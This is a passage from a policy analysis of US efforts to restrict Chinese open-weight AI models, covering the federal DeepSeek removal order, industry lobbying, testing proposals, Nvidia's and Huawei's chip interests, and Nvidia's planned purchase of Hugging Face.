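But the Court relied on the risk that China would obtain data on TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. A downloaded model sends no data back to its developer, so the government would need another reason to remove it, such as security flaws. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Removing a model because it repeats Beijing's view of Taiwan would be much harder to defend, since courts are most suspicious of laws that single out a political viewpoint.

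### The order against DeepSeek

The government avoids most of these legal problems when it restricts only what it buys and uses itself. On October 20, 2026, the Federal Register published Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The removal also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*). Private companies and individuals may keep using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

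Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, had signed the order months earlier. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter June 26, but most reports give July 24. Agencies had 60 days from the date of the letter to request exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If July 24 is right, that period ended on September 22, four weeks before the order became public.

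Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. He objects that the company stores data in China, collects personal information when people create accounts, and could pass on what federal employees type. None of this applies to an agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. He adds that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the example reported in IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) is a set of flaws in the iPhone app.

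The order places no requirements on Hugging Face as a file host. Outside government, it mainly affects contractors. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must check whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in work for civilian agencies. They have three business days to report any use they find. A company that sells an agency a search tool built on DeepSeek's weights would have to replace the model, even if the tool ran entirely in the United States.

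Separate orders from the Department of War and the director of national intelligence cover national security systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), these orders are narrower than the civilian order, which also covers products that others built with DeepSeek. A contractor may therefore have to remove a tool from its work for the Treasury but not from its work for the military. The civilian order probably reduced government use of DeepSeek only a little, because several agencies and states had already restricted it.

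### Who wants restrictions

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, has described how officials could discourage Chinese models without a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes his advice to create enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". He warned against also frightening the biggest cloud companies, because that would "just drive startups to sketchier providers."

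Under Ball's middle course, banks would stop using Kimi while start-ups kept buying access to it from large American cloud companies. That would be difficult to arrange, because those companies also sell to banks and have cautious lawyers. They would also have less reason to keep offering the model if banks stopped using it.

Ball also argues that open weights discourage investment in better models. Stout replies that Linux, a free operating system, didn't end investment in software but moved the profits to other products. Because Chinese laboratories give their models away, he doubts that they could be dumping, which means selling below cost to ruin competitors and then raising prices. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed somewhat weakens his argument about dumping, because a company can win users with free models and charge for later ones. The old free models would still limit how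 much it could charge.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, attributes the push for restrictions to the leading closed laboratories, which he wrote "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

OpenAI's public statements don't fit that description well. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in conversations with the administration about banning Chinese open models. OpenAI also joined an industry letter against restricting them, and told the New York Times that both open and closed models had a role. But Brockman spoke only about his own conversations, and the company could still have lobbied for narrower measures.

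Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a blog post that *Regulate, Don't Ban* quotes, it opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants to prevent distillation by companies in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". It also favours "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed." A rule against distillation could remove many of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, but its complaint about distillation may still be valid. Stout cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

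*Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that Anthropic should take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. But a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles, not digital files sent over the internet. The commission therefore probably couldn't block downloads of K3, though it could stop a hard drive containing K3 at the border.

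### Testing as a condition of access

Two articles in Just Security propose testing as an alternative to an immediate ban. *Regulate, Don’t Ban* would let any model, Chinese or American, onto the market if it passed tests for dangerous hacking ability, help with biological weapons and escape from human control. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends publishing test results first, then developing voluntary standards, and finally basing supply-chain restrictions on the evidence.

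The choice of tests could decide whether a Chinese model is restricted. In July, American and British government testers found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, so it might pass a test of dangerous abilities. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes also measuring how closely a model follows the Chinese Communist Party's views, and concludes that no Chinese model so far would come close to meeting its standards. Applying those standards would have much the same effect as a ban, and the political test could conflict with the First Amendment.

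Neither proposal deals fully with how open models spread. If Hugging Face had to wait for a test before publishing a new Chinese model, ModelScope could publish it immediately. If Hugging Face published first and the model later failed the test, people would already have downloaded it. Government testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but Commerce withheld the results for months, and most interest in a new model has passed by then.

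Derivatives would be even harder to test. A model can pass and then lose its safety training a few minutes after someone downloads it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that a strong testing centre would cost $60 million a year. People add about 200 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day, or 73,000 a year, so the centre would have about $820 for each if it spent its whole budget on them. It would have to test only the most popular versions.

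### How much of the market is Chinese, and who could switch

The share of use at stake depends on what one counts. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year, the figure Just Security gave in another article. National Law Review provides two other measures:

| Measure | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | 41% | Downloads of Chinese models from one site over a year |
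| New derivatives on Hugging Face | About 40% | New modified models with Qwen as their base |
| OpenRouter traffic in mid-2026 | About 61% | Text that Chinese models processed through one service |

The 41% is a share of downloads, which measure use poorly, and it depends on whether an American company's modified version of Qwen counts as Chinese. The share on OpenRouter measures use better, but OpenRouter's customers choose between models on price more readily than most companies do.

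If Hugging Face deleted every Chinese model and 60% of the lost downloads continued elsewhere, the remaining 40% would equal about 16% of the site's current downloads. Many of the users who stopped downloading Chinese models would download an American or Korean model instead. Officials would count that as a success, even though people would be using just as much AI.

Some companies could change models quickly. DoorDash allows several families of Chinese models, and its co-founder has said an internal system sends some tasks to Kimi. The company could send those tasks to an American model instead, but the House investigation found no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

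Anysphere, which makes Cursor, would find it harder to replace Kimi because it built its Composer 2 model on a version of it, and would have to repeat much of its own training and testing. Deleting Kimi from Hugging Face would hardly affect Anysphere, which already has the weights, but a rule that covered derivatives could force it to withdraw Composer 2.

Banks and hospitals would probably obey a ban, and they would be the least able to send confidential data abroad. Most would have to pay more for another model. A hobbyist with Qwen on a laptop could keep using it and find the next version on ModelScope. People outside the United States could do the same, but if Hugging Face removed Chinese models, they too would lose a convenient place to find versions made by others.

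Suppose 1,000 American companies use K3, 600 of them through American inference providers, 250 on machines they control and 150 through Moonshot or another foreign provider. If Hugging Face deleted the file, none would lose access. If Washington barred American providers from selling access to it, 200 of the 600 might rent machines to run the model themselves, 150 might switch to a foreign provider and 250 might stop using it. The number of companies using K3 would then fall by 25%, but the number sending their data to a foreign provider would double, from 150 to 300.

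## What chip makers gain from open weights: Nvidia and Huawei

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, opposed the American proposals to restrict Chinese models, and it had a commercial reason to do so. Free models make its chips more valuable, as cheap petrol does for cars, because anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia*, notes that this hardware is usually Nvidia's GPUs, and that Hugging Face uses Nvidia chips for its own paid hosting.

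### Where the customer's money goes

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI, Nvidia supplies all the chips, and half of any spending on computing goes to chips. The other half pays for buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit. If the company rents a closed model, the laboratory might spend $400,000 running the model and $200,000 training the next one, and keep $400,000 for salaries, marketing and profit. Nvidia would receive half of the $600,000 spent on computing, or $300,000.

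If the company buys access to an open model instead, the inference provider often owes the developer nothing. Margins are thin because many providers can sell the same model. Suppose this one keeps $100,000 and spends $900,000 on computing. Nvidia would then receive $450,000, or 50% more.

Nvidia's gain from open weights would be larger if closed laboratories didn't spend so much of their income on training. Someone had to train the open model too, but the customer who runs it didn't pay for that training. If free models left developers unable to afford the next round of training, Nvidia would eventually lose the chip sales that come from it.

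The comparison also assumes that the company spends as much on the open model as on the closed one. Nvidia gets 45 cents of each dollar spent on the open model and 30 cents of each dollar spent on the closed one, so it would receive less if the company's spending fell by more than a third. Spending could easily fall that much, because many companies choose open models to save money. In February 2026 Nvidia announced that several inference providers had cut AI costs by up to ten times with open models on its Blackwell chips, though some of that saving probably came from the newer chips. If the company's bill fell to $100,000, Nvidia would receive $45,000. The company would then have to use almost seven times as much AI for Nvidia to receive the $300,000 it got from the closed model.

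So far, demand for chips has grown despite falling prices. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*. But laboratories with closed models were expanding too, so this growth doesn't show which kind of model is better for Nvidia.

The open model may also run on a rival's chips. If more than a third of its computing moved to chips from another maker, Nvidia would again earn less than from the closed model. A closed laboratory can switch chips as well, which makes the open model look better for Nvidia:

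| Case | Spending on computing | Nvidia receives |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, all on Nvidia chips | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Open model, all on Nvidia chips | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| Open model, customer spends half as much | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| Open model, half on a rival's chips | $900,000 | $225,000 |
| Closed model, half on the laboratory's own chips | $600,000 | $150,000 |

### Customers who make their own chips

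The last row describes a real risk for Nvidia. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing chips with Broadcom. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on chips from Google and Amazon, and Google runs its closed Gemini models on its own chips. Nolan argues that owning Hugging Face would help Nvidia protect its position against large technology companies that are building their own hardware.

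Open models give Nvidia many small customers with little bargaining power. A hospital that runs Qwen on two servers can't design its own chip or pressure Nvidia by threatening to buy from someone else, as a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a year on computing can. These customers can still rent Google's or Amazon's chips, and many open models also run on AMD hardware.

Open models also increase chip sales because people can download them and run them at home, which they can't do with closed models. Nvidia's edge computing business, which includes personal computers and workstations, had revenue of $7.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia. That was about 7% of the company's total, and much of it was unrelated to language models, so these sales are a minor motive for now.

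### Warnings to investors

Nvidia first warned investors about the risk of restrictions on Chinese open models in a quarterly report dated May 28, 2025, The Standard reported. Nvidia said any rule limiting its ability to support applications built on models such as DeepSeek or Qwen "could have a material impact" on its business. It added that the US government was already considering such limits, which "would favor our foreign competitors".

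Companies list many risks in these reports, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Nvidia expected a ban. The statement that the government was considering limits is more informative, because Nvidia's finance chief signed the report and could face legal penalties for knowingly false statements, while most of what is known about the American proposals of 2025 comes from unnamed sources. The report doesn't identify the agency or the measure.

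Nvidia was worried about losing chip users abroad as well as a few models. A model's weights are the same on every chip, but the software that processes them has to suit each chip's memory and processors. Tuning that software can make a model run much faster on the same hardware. If American law stopped Nvidia from doing this work for Qwen, people abroad could still download Qwen, but they would have more reason to run it on another company's chips.

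Nvidia has continued to tune popular open models for its hardware. In August 2026 it announced an initiative that includes DeepSeek's V4 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, and models from Google and Nvidia itself. Mint's *Nvidia expands support for Chinese AI models as US-China rivalry intensifies* relays a CNBC report in which an unnamed employee said developers "will choose the stack that the model is optimized for". The same week, Nvidia repeated its warning to investors and added Kimi to the list of models.

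Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this support is good for the United States. "America wins when models like DeepSeek and Qwen run best on American infrastructure," he told analysts in May 2025. The argument is plausible if the same models would otherwise run on Chinese chips, but weaker if customers would otherwise use American models, which would mostly run on American chips anyway.

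### The open letter and the lobbying

Huang publicly defended Chinese models soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he said in a July 21 interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He added that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use the Chinese ones. At the time, two Nvidia customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were warning Washington about those models. One OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

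Three days after the interview, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asks policymakers to:

- help start-ups and researchers get access to computing power
- pay for shared datasets, tools and tests
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- deal with the theft of closed models through targeted laws and contracts, without restricting distillation in general

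Meeting the request for more computing power would also bring Nvidia more business. Two days after the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 from the outputs of an Anthropic model, the letter called distillation a common and legitimate technique, but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real concern.

The letter also acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it says that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach, which it had disclosed a week earlier, is a good example of the second point. It doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers from the same model, and the letter offers no evidence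 on that.

The letter never mentions China, although a possible ban on Chinese models prompted the dispute. Most of its arguments concern open models in general, and many would still hold if Washington banned Chinese models and American developers released equally good ones. But for now, a ban would remove many of the best open models.

Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Dell builds servers around Nvidia's chips, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face hosts the files. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backed Civitai, also signed, as did Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Mozilla. CrowdStrike signed too, three months before it reported on hackers' use of DeepSeek's model. Google didn't sign, although its executives shared Nvidia's concerns in private.

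According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to lock in their lead. The executives worked out a response in private messages, phone calls and video meetings. Huang became the public face of the campaign and wrote his first post on X on the day of the letter. An alliance for open security tools that Nvidia had launched grew from a handful of members to more than 230. On July 28 Huang discussed open models in Washington with Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, according to Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

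Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and mostly about money. That seems a fair description of both sides. The newspaper attributes the administration's retreat to the industry's outcry, but officials also wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, so it isn't clear how much Nvidia influenced the decision.

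### Huawei and DeepSeek

Huawei, the Chinese company that makes Ascend AI chips, has the same reason as Nvidia to want good free models, and arguably needs them more. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that Huawei has its own models, called Pangu, but no leading laboratory to prove that its chips can train and run the best ones. DeepSeek can fill that role, and Huawei can supply the computing power that DeepSeek needs but can't buy elsewhere.

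DeepSeek's cooperation with Huawei became public in April 2026, when DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model adapted for Huawei's chips. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4's training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Earlier that month, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had said on a podcast that "the day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

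In June the government of Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, announced that a team led by the company had further trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The team used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The city government has an interest in promoting a local company. Further training takes far less computing than training a large model from scratch. Feng (2026), *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chip makers have succeeded in running models but still struggle to train them.

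The evidence that Huawei's chips can run models is stronger. On September 30 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. On December 1 it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips for paying customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, the system typically started answering in about 0.28 seconds and then produced roughly 138 tokens a second for each request. DeepSeek chose the period and published the figures itself. Most of the input had also already been processed and saved, which makes it easier to start answering quickly.

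DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. If V5 succeeds, it would be much better evidence that a leading laboratory can do without Nvidia than the Shenzhen announcement is.

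### If Chinese models are tuned first for Chinese chips

Nvidia has little revenue left to lose in China. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. A year later Nvidia was again selling some older chips there, which brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. In November the company stopped shipping some of those chips, including the H200.

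The bigger risk is in other countries, where many people also use Chinese models. Suppose a company in Jakarta can choose between an Nvidia server and a Huawei server that cost the same to run, and DeepSeek's latest model produces 1,000 tokens a second on each. If DeepSeek then tunes the model to produce 1,500 on the Huawei server, the same amount of text costs a third less there. The company might choose Huawei even if Nvidia's server were faster with every other model. TechNode reports that Huawei has started to offer Ascend 950 computing to foreign customers through its cloud service.

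Open weights also limit this advantage. When DeepSeek publishes a model, Nvidia's engineers can download and tune it without the laboratory's cooperation, which they would need for a closed model. DeepSeek's December code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Being first may therefore give Huawei a lead of only weeks, unless an American rule stops Nvidia from catching up. Huawei also has trouble making enough good chips. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of its processors and memory meets the intended standard, so the company sells the weaker parts in slower versions.

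Huang blames American policy for Huawei's progress. In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, he argued that banning all chip sales to China would push it to build up its own industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks not selling is the right strategy, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The cooperation between Huawei and DeepSeek fits Huang's argument but doesn't prove it. Washington approved sales of the H200 early in 2026, but Beijing then restricted them, so China seems to want its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia's chips are available.

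### The halt in Southeast Asia

Nvidia can lobby for open models, but it can't sell advanced chips to many countries without the US government's permission. In April 2025 officials told the company it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had made for that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had already ordered.

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres limits the computing power those centres may provide to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Within about a week, Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to all of these countries except Brazil, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. The story relies on three unnamed people,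 who didn't know whether the halt was temporary.

The region matters a great deal to Nvidia, which booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% from the year before, though that figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days from November 19, or until mid-February, to get a licence, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. An executive at a cloud company complained that nobody knew how to apply. Banks also halted about $500 million in lending to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance.

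Nvidia's support for open models did not protect it from this rule. The rule could also delay the free Chinese models that help Nvidia sell chips.

### Pressing a host through its chip supplier

A government could try to use this dependence against companies that host models, for example by attaching conditions to chip licences. Nvidia noted in its 2025 report that officials had already used licence conditions to limit how foreign firms offer large groups of GPUs as a service. The November rule makes some licences depend on which customers a data centre serves, and a future rule could make them depend on which models it runs.

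Suppose an inference provider in Kuala Lumpur has 1,000 Nvidia GPUs and wants 1,000 more, but the US government will license the sale only if the provider stops selling access to Kimi K3. The provider could refuse and keep running K3 on the chips it has. A chip supplier therefore has less power than the payment companies that pressed Civitai, because they could cut off the site's card income almost at once. Nvidia's report warned that the government might one day require chips that officials could track or slow down remotely. A provider with such chips couldn't count on being able to use them after refusing the government's condition.

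The method would work badly against Hugging Face's file storage, which needs disks and network connections rather than GPUs, though a cut in chip supplies would hurt the company's paid hosting and its Spaces. Hugging Face can also buy chips within the United States without an export licence, so officials would have no licence to attach conditions to. They would have to ask Nvidia to pressure Hugging Face informally, which may become much easier once Nvidia owns it.

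There is no public evidence that any government has asked Nvidia to pressure a hosting platform over a model, but there is some evidence that the White House can influence the company in other ways. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 during a scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. He testified to Congress on December 1, and lawmakers said afterward that the White House had given him guidance on his answers. He also testified that the White House had asked for Nvidia's reported $25 million donation to its new ballroom, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

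In July, however, Nvidia openly opposed restrictions that senior officials were considering, even though it depended on the same administration for export licences, and nothing public suggests that the government punished it. But Nvidia had powerful allies then and was defending its own sales. It would have less reason to resist a quiet request about a single model. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about a thousandth of what Nvidia booked through Singapore in 2025.

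Beijing has less influence over Nvidia, which now sells little in China. Chinese regulators were still investigating the company in 2025, though, over whether its compliance with American export rules discriminated against Chinese customers. Beijing would have more influence over a host that used Huawei's chips. If the provider in Kuala Lumpur bought its next 1,000 chips from Huawei, it would avoid Washington's conditions on those chips, but it would need a Chinese company for spare parts and software updates. China could then put pressure on the provider over a model such as R1 1776, the version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers questions Beijing censors.

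## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face. Nvidia has a reason to protect the platform because it earns more when people run free models, but it also needs the US government's permission to sell many of its chips abroad. In early December, regulators had not yet approved the sale, and Hugging Face remained a separate company.

### The price, and an offer Hugging Face had refused

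Huang gave the exact price as $12,930,300,000. According to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission divides this into about $11.9 billion in cash for shareholders and up to $1 billion in shares to keep employees. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at $150 million, which makes the price about 86 times revenue.

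A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* that the offer valued the company at $7 billion. At that valuation, Nvidia would have bought about 7% of the company. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that this would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder. Lilly (2026) notes in *It's Official* that Delangue had called "concentration of power" the biggest risk in AI.

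Delangue was still reluctant to take a dominant investor in June 2026, according to Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026). Over the summer he approached Huang, and they agreed on a sale within weeks. Delangue said open-source AI was at a turning point and needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility". He had said in June that the company could fund itself from revenue, so it did not urgently need money.

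According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face in 2023, so they will receive some of the purchase money. Salesforce, another investor, reportedly tried to buy the company first. Salesforce doesn't sell AI chips, so it would have had less reason to favour one chip maker, but like Nvidia, it is an American company.

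### What Nvidia promised and what it left out

Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models "from every model builder", and that developers could choose their own software, cloud company, inference provider and chips, without having to use Nvidia hardware. Delangue told reporters that Hugging Face would be an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*).

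The announcement doesn't mention default settings. Suppose 1,000 companies a day use Hugging Face to put a model on rented hardware, and 600 of them accept the preselected provider. Nvidia could change the default to a provider that uses its chips and win most of those 600 without breaking its promise, because the companies could still choose another provider. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) lists this kind of steering as the main thing to watch.

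Huang also made no promise about search results or the list of trending models. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site, and a small change in ranking could help them without anyone outside the company noticing. He didn't mention usage data either. If AMD's engineers put an unreleased model in a private repository after the sale, a competitor's subsidiary would be storing it, and the announcement contains no assurance that Nvidia's chip designers couldn't see it.

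The pledges also don't mention government requests. Huang could have promised to publish removal orders or to challenge vague ones in court. The phrase "every model builder" literally includes Moonshot and DeepSeek, but an American law against hosting their models would override a company's promise.

Few people could enforce the promises Huang did make. He made them in a blog post, which is not a contract with the platform's users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to choose to bring the case. Nvidia's shareholders could sue if a false statement cost them money, but Hugging Face is too small to affect the share price much. Hugging Face's former shareholders would already have their cash, so they would have little reason to sue.

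GitHub is a useful comparison. When Microsoft bought it in 2018, it said GitHub would operate independently. In August 2025 GitHub's chief executive announced that he was leaving, and Microsoft moved the company into its own AI division without breaking any binding commitment.

Competition may restrain Nvidia more than the law does. In *Nvidia*, Morningstar expects model developers to stay on Hugging Face unless Nvidia changes the platform to its own advantage. The risk of losing them would deter an obvious change, such as dropping support for AMD chips, more than a gradual one.

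### Where Hugging Face is in law

Where a company is incorporated, where it does business, where it keeps its data and who owns it all affect which governments can give it orders. News reports often reduce these facts to a single nationality, which is especially misleading for Hugging Face because its founders are French.

Hugging Face, Inc. appears to be a Delaware corporation, but the state matters little because sanctions and export controls are federal law. They bind the company wherever its employees work, so it could not avoid an American order by giving the task to someone in Paris.

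**Place of business.** *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) calls Hugging Face a New York start-up. The company also has a Paris office and a French subsidiary. Many employees work remotely, and the company doesn't seem to publish how many are in each country. French authorities can give orders to the subsidiary, search the office and question people there.

**Location of data.** Hugging Face normally stores files in the United States and has let paying organisations choose European storage. European storage gives limited protection because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets investigators demand data that an American company controls even if the server is abroad. It gives even less protection against a removal order, since an employee in the United States can delete a file stored in Europe.

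Hugging Face's best-known investors were American, and Nvidia is a Delaware corporation with an address in Santa Clara, California (Nvidia, 2026), so the sale barely changes which country's laws apply to the platform. A sale to a Chinese buyer would have changed more, and the US government could have blocked it on national security grounds.

The founders' nationality doesn't give France power over the American parent company, but it could matter for them personally, since French criminal law covers some offences that citizens commit abroad. Physical presence usually matters more. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris, as part of an investigation into crimes on the service. Durov is a French citizen, but Telegram was based in Dubai, and police could arrest him because he had come to France.

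France might also influence the sale through its foreign investment rules. Foreign buyers need the economy ministry's approval to take control of French businesses in certain sensitive fields, which include some AI research. If the Paris subsidiary qualifies, the ministry could attach conditions, such as keeping research jobs in France. Its power would mainly apply to the French business, not the whole platform.

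Although the sale leaves the applicable laws mostly unchanged, it gives several governments new ways to put pressure on Hugging Face:

| Government | Before the sale | What the sale adds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Orders to the company, its staff and its American suppliers | Chip export licences and investigations of Nvidia |
| France | Orders to the Paris subsidiary and its staff | A separate competition case against Nvidia |
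| European Union | Fines under the Digital Services Act | Fines that might take account of Nvidia's revenue |
| Britain | Fines, and court orders to block the site | Fines that might take account of Nvidia's revenue |
| China | Blocking the site, which it already does | A competition case against Nvidia, and control over Chinese purchases of its chips |

The purchase could greatly increase the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act, which is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. That is about $9 million for Hugging Face alone, but almost $28 billion for Nvidia, whose revenue is about $463 billion a year at the pace of its latest quarter. The European Commission would be very unlikely to seek a fine close to that over a model-hosting site, and Nvidia would dispute whether its revenue should count. But Nvidia's lawyers would still take a request from the Commission more seriously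 than a company with $9 million at stake might.

### A richer owner with more to lose

A wealthy owner can afford to fight government pressure. A lawsuit that cost $15 million would take a tenth of Hugging Face's annual revenue, while Nvidia brought in $15 million every 17 minutes in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia also has lobbyists and access to the president, and it used both in July when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

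Hugging Face would also have a legal argument against informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. But in *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, the Court held that social media users couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that officials caused platforms to remove their posts. Someone who uploaded a model would have similar trouble proving why Hugging Face removed it. The company would know the reason, so a legal challenge would depend largely on whether its owner wanted to sue.

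Nvidia may not want to resist government pressure, because it regularly needs favours from the same government. In April 2025 it promised to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, and the administration praised it. The next day it disclosed a new licence requirement for chip exports to China, which it then expected to cost $5.5 billion, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the government got 25% of the revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*.

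Suppose an official asked Nvidia to take down one Chinese model, and refusing created a 1% chance of another $5.5 billion loss. The expected cost of refusing would be $55 million, more than a third of Hugging Face's annual revenue. Nvidia might comply even if its lawyers were sure they could win in court. An independent Hugging Face would not face this cost because it doesn't export chips.

Nvidia warned in its September filing that government limits on Chinese models could materially harm Hugging Face's business, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia also told investors some groups were lobbying for stricter controls on open-source AI, and that many important open models come from China.

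The same account lists Nvidia's financial performance among the things at risk. Losing the platform's income alone would probably do little harm, because Nvidia takes in as much revenue in about three hours as Hugging Face does in a year. Morningstar calls the purchase immaterial to Nvidia's future results. A ban would hurt Nvidia more by reducing demand for chips to run the models.

Nvidia became more vulnerable to pressure in November. After Huang resigned, Delangue promised to "keep fighting for open-source AI" but gave no new details about the sale, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Days later, Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export compliance, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales*. Since 2024, the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a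 Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The department asked Nvidia for documents in May 2025, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*.

The board also said it did not intend to reinstate Huang, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. It reversed itself within a week, after Trump's lobbying, which makes it easier to imagine the company giving in to pressure over a single model.

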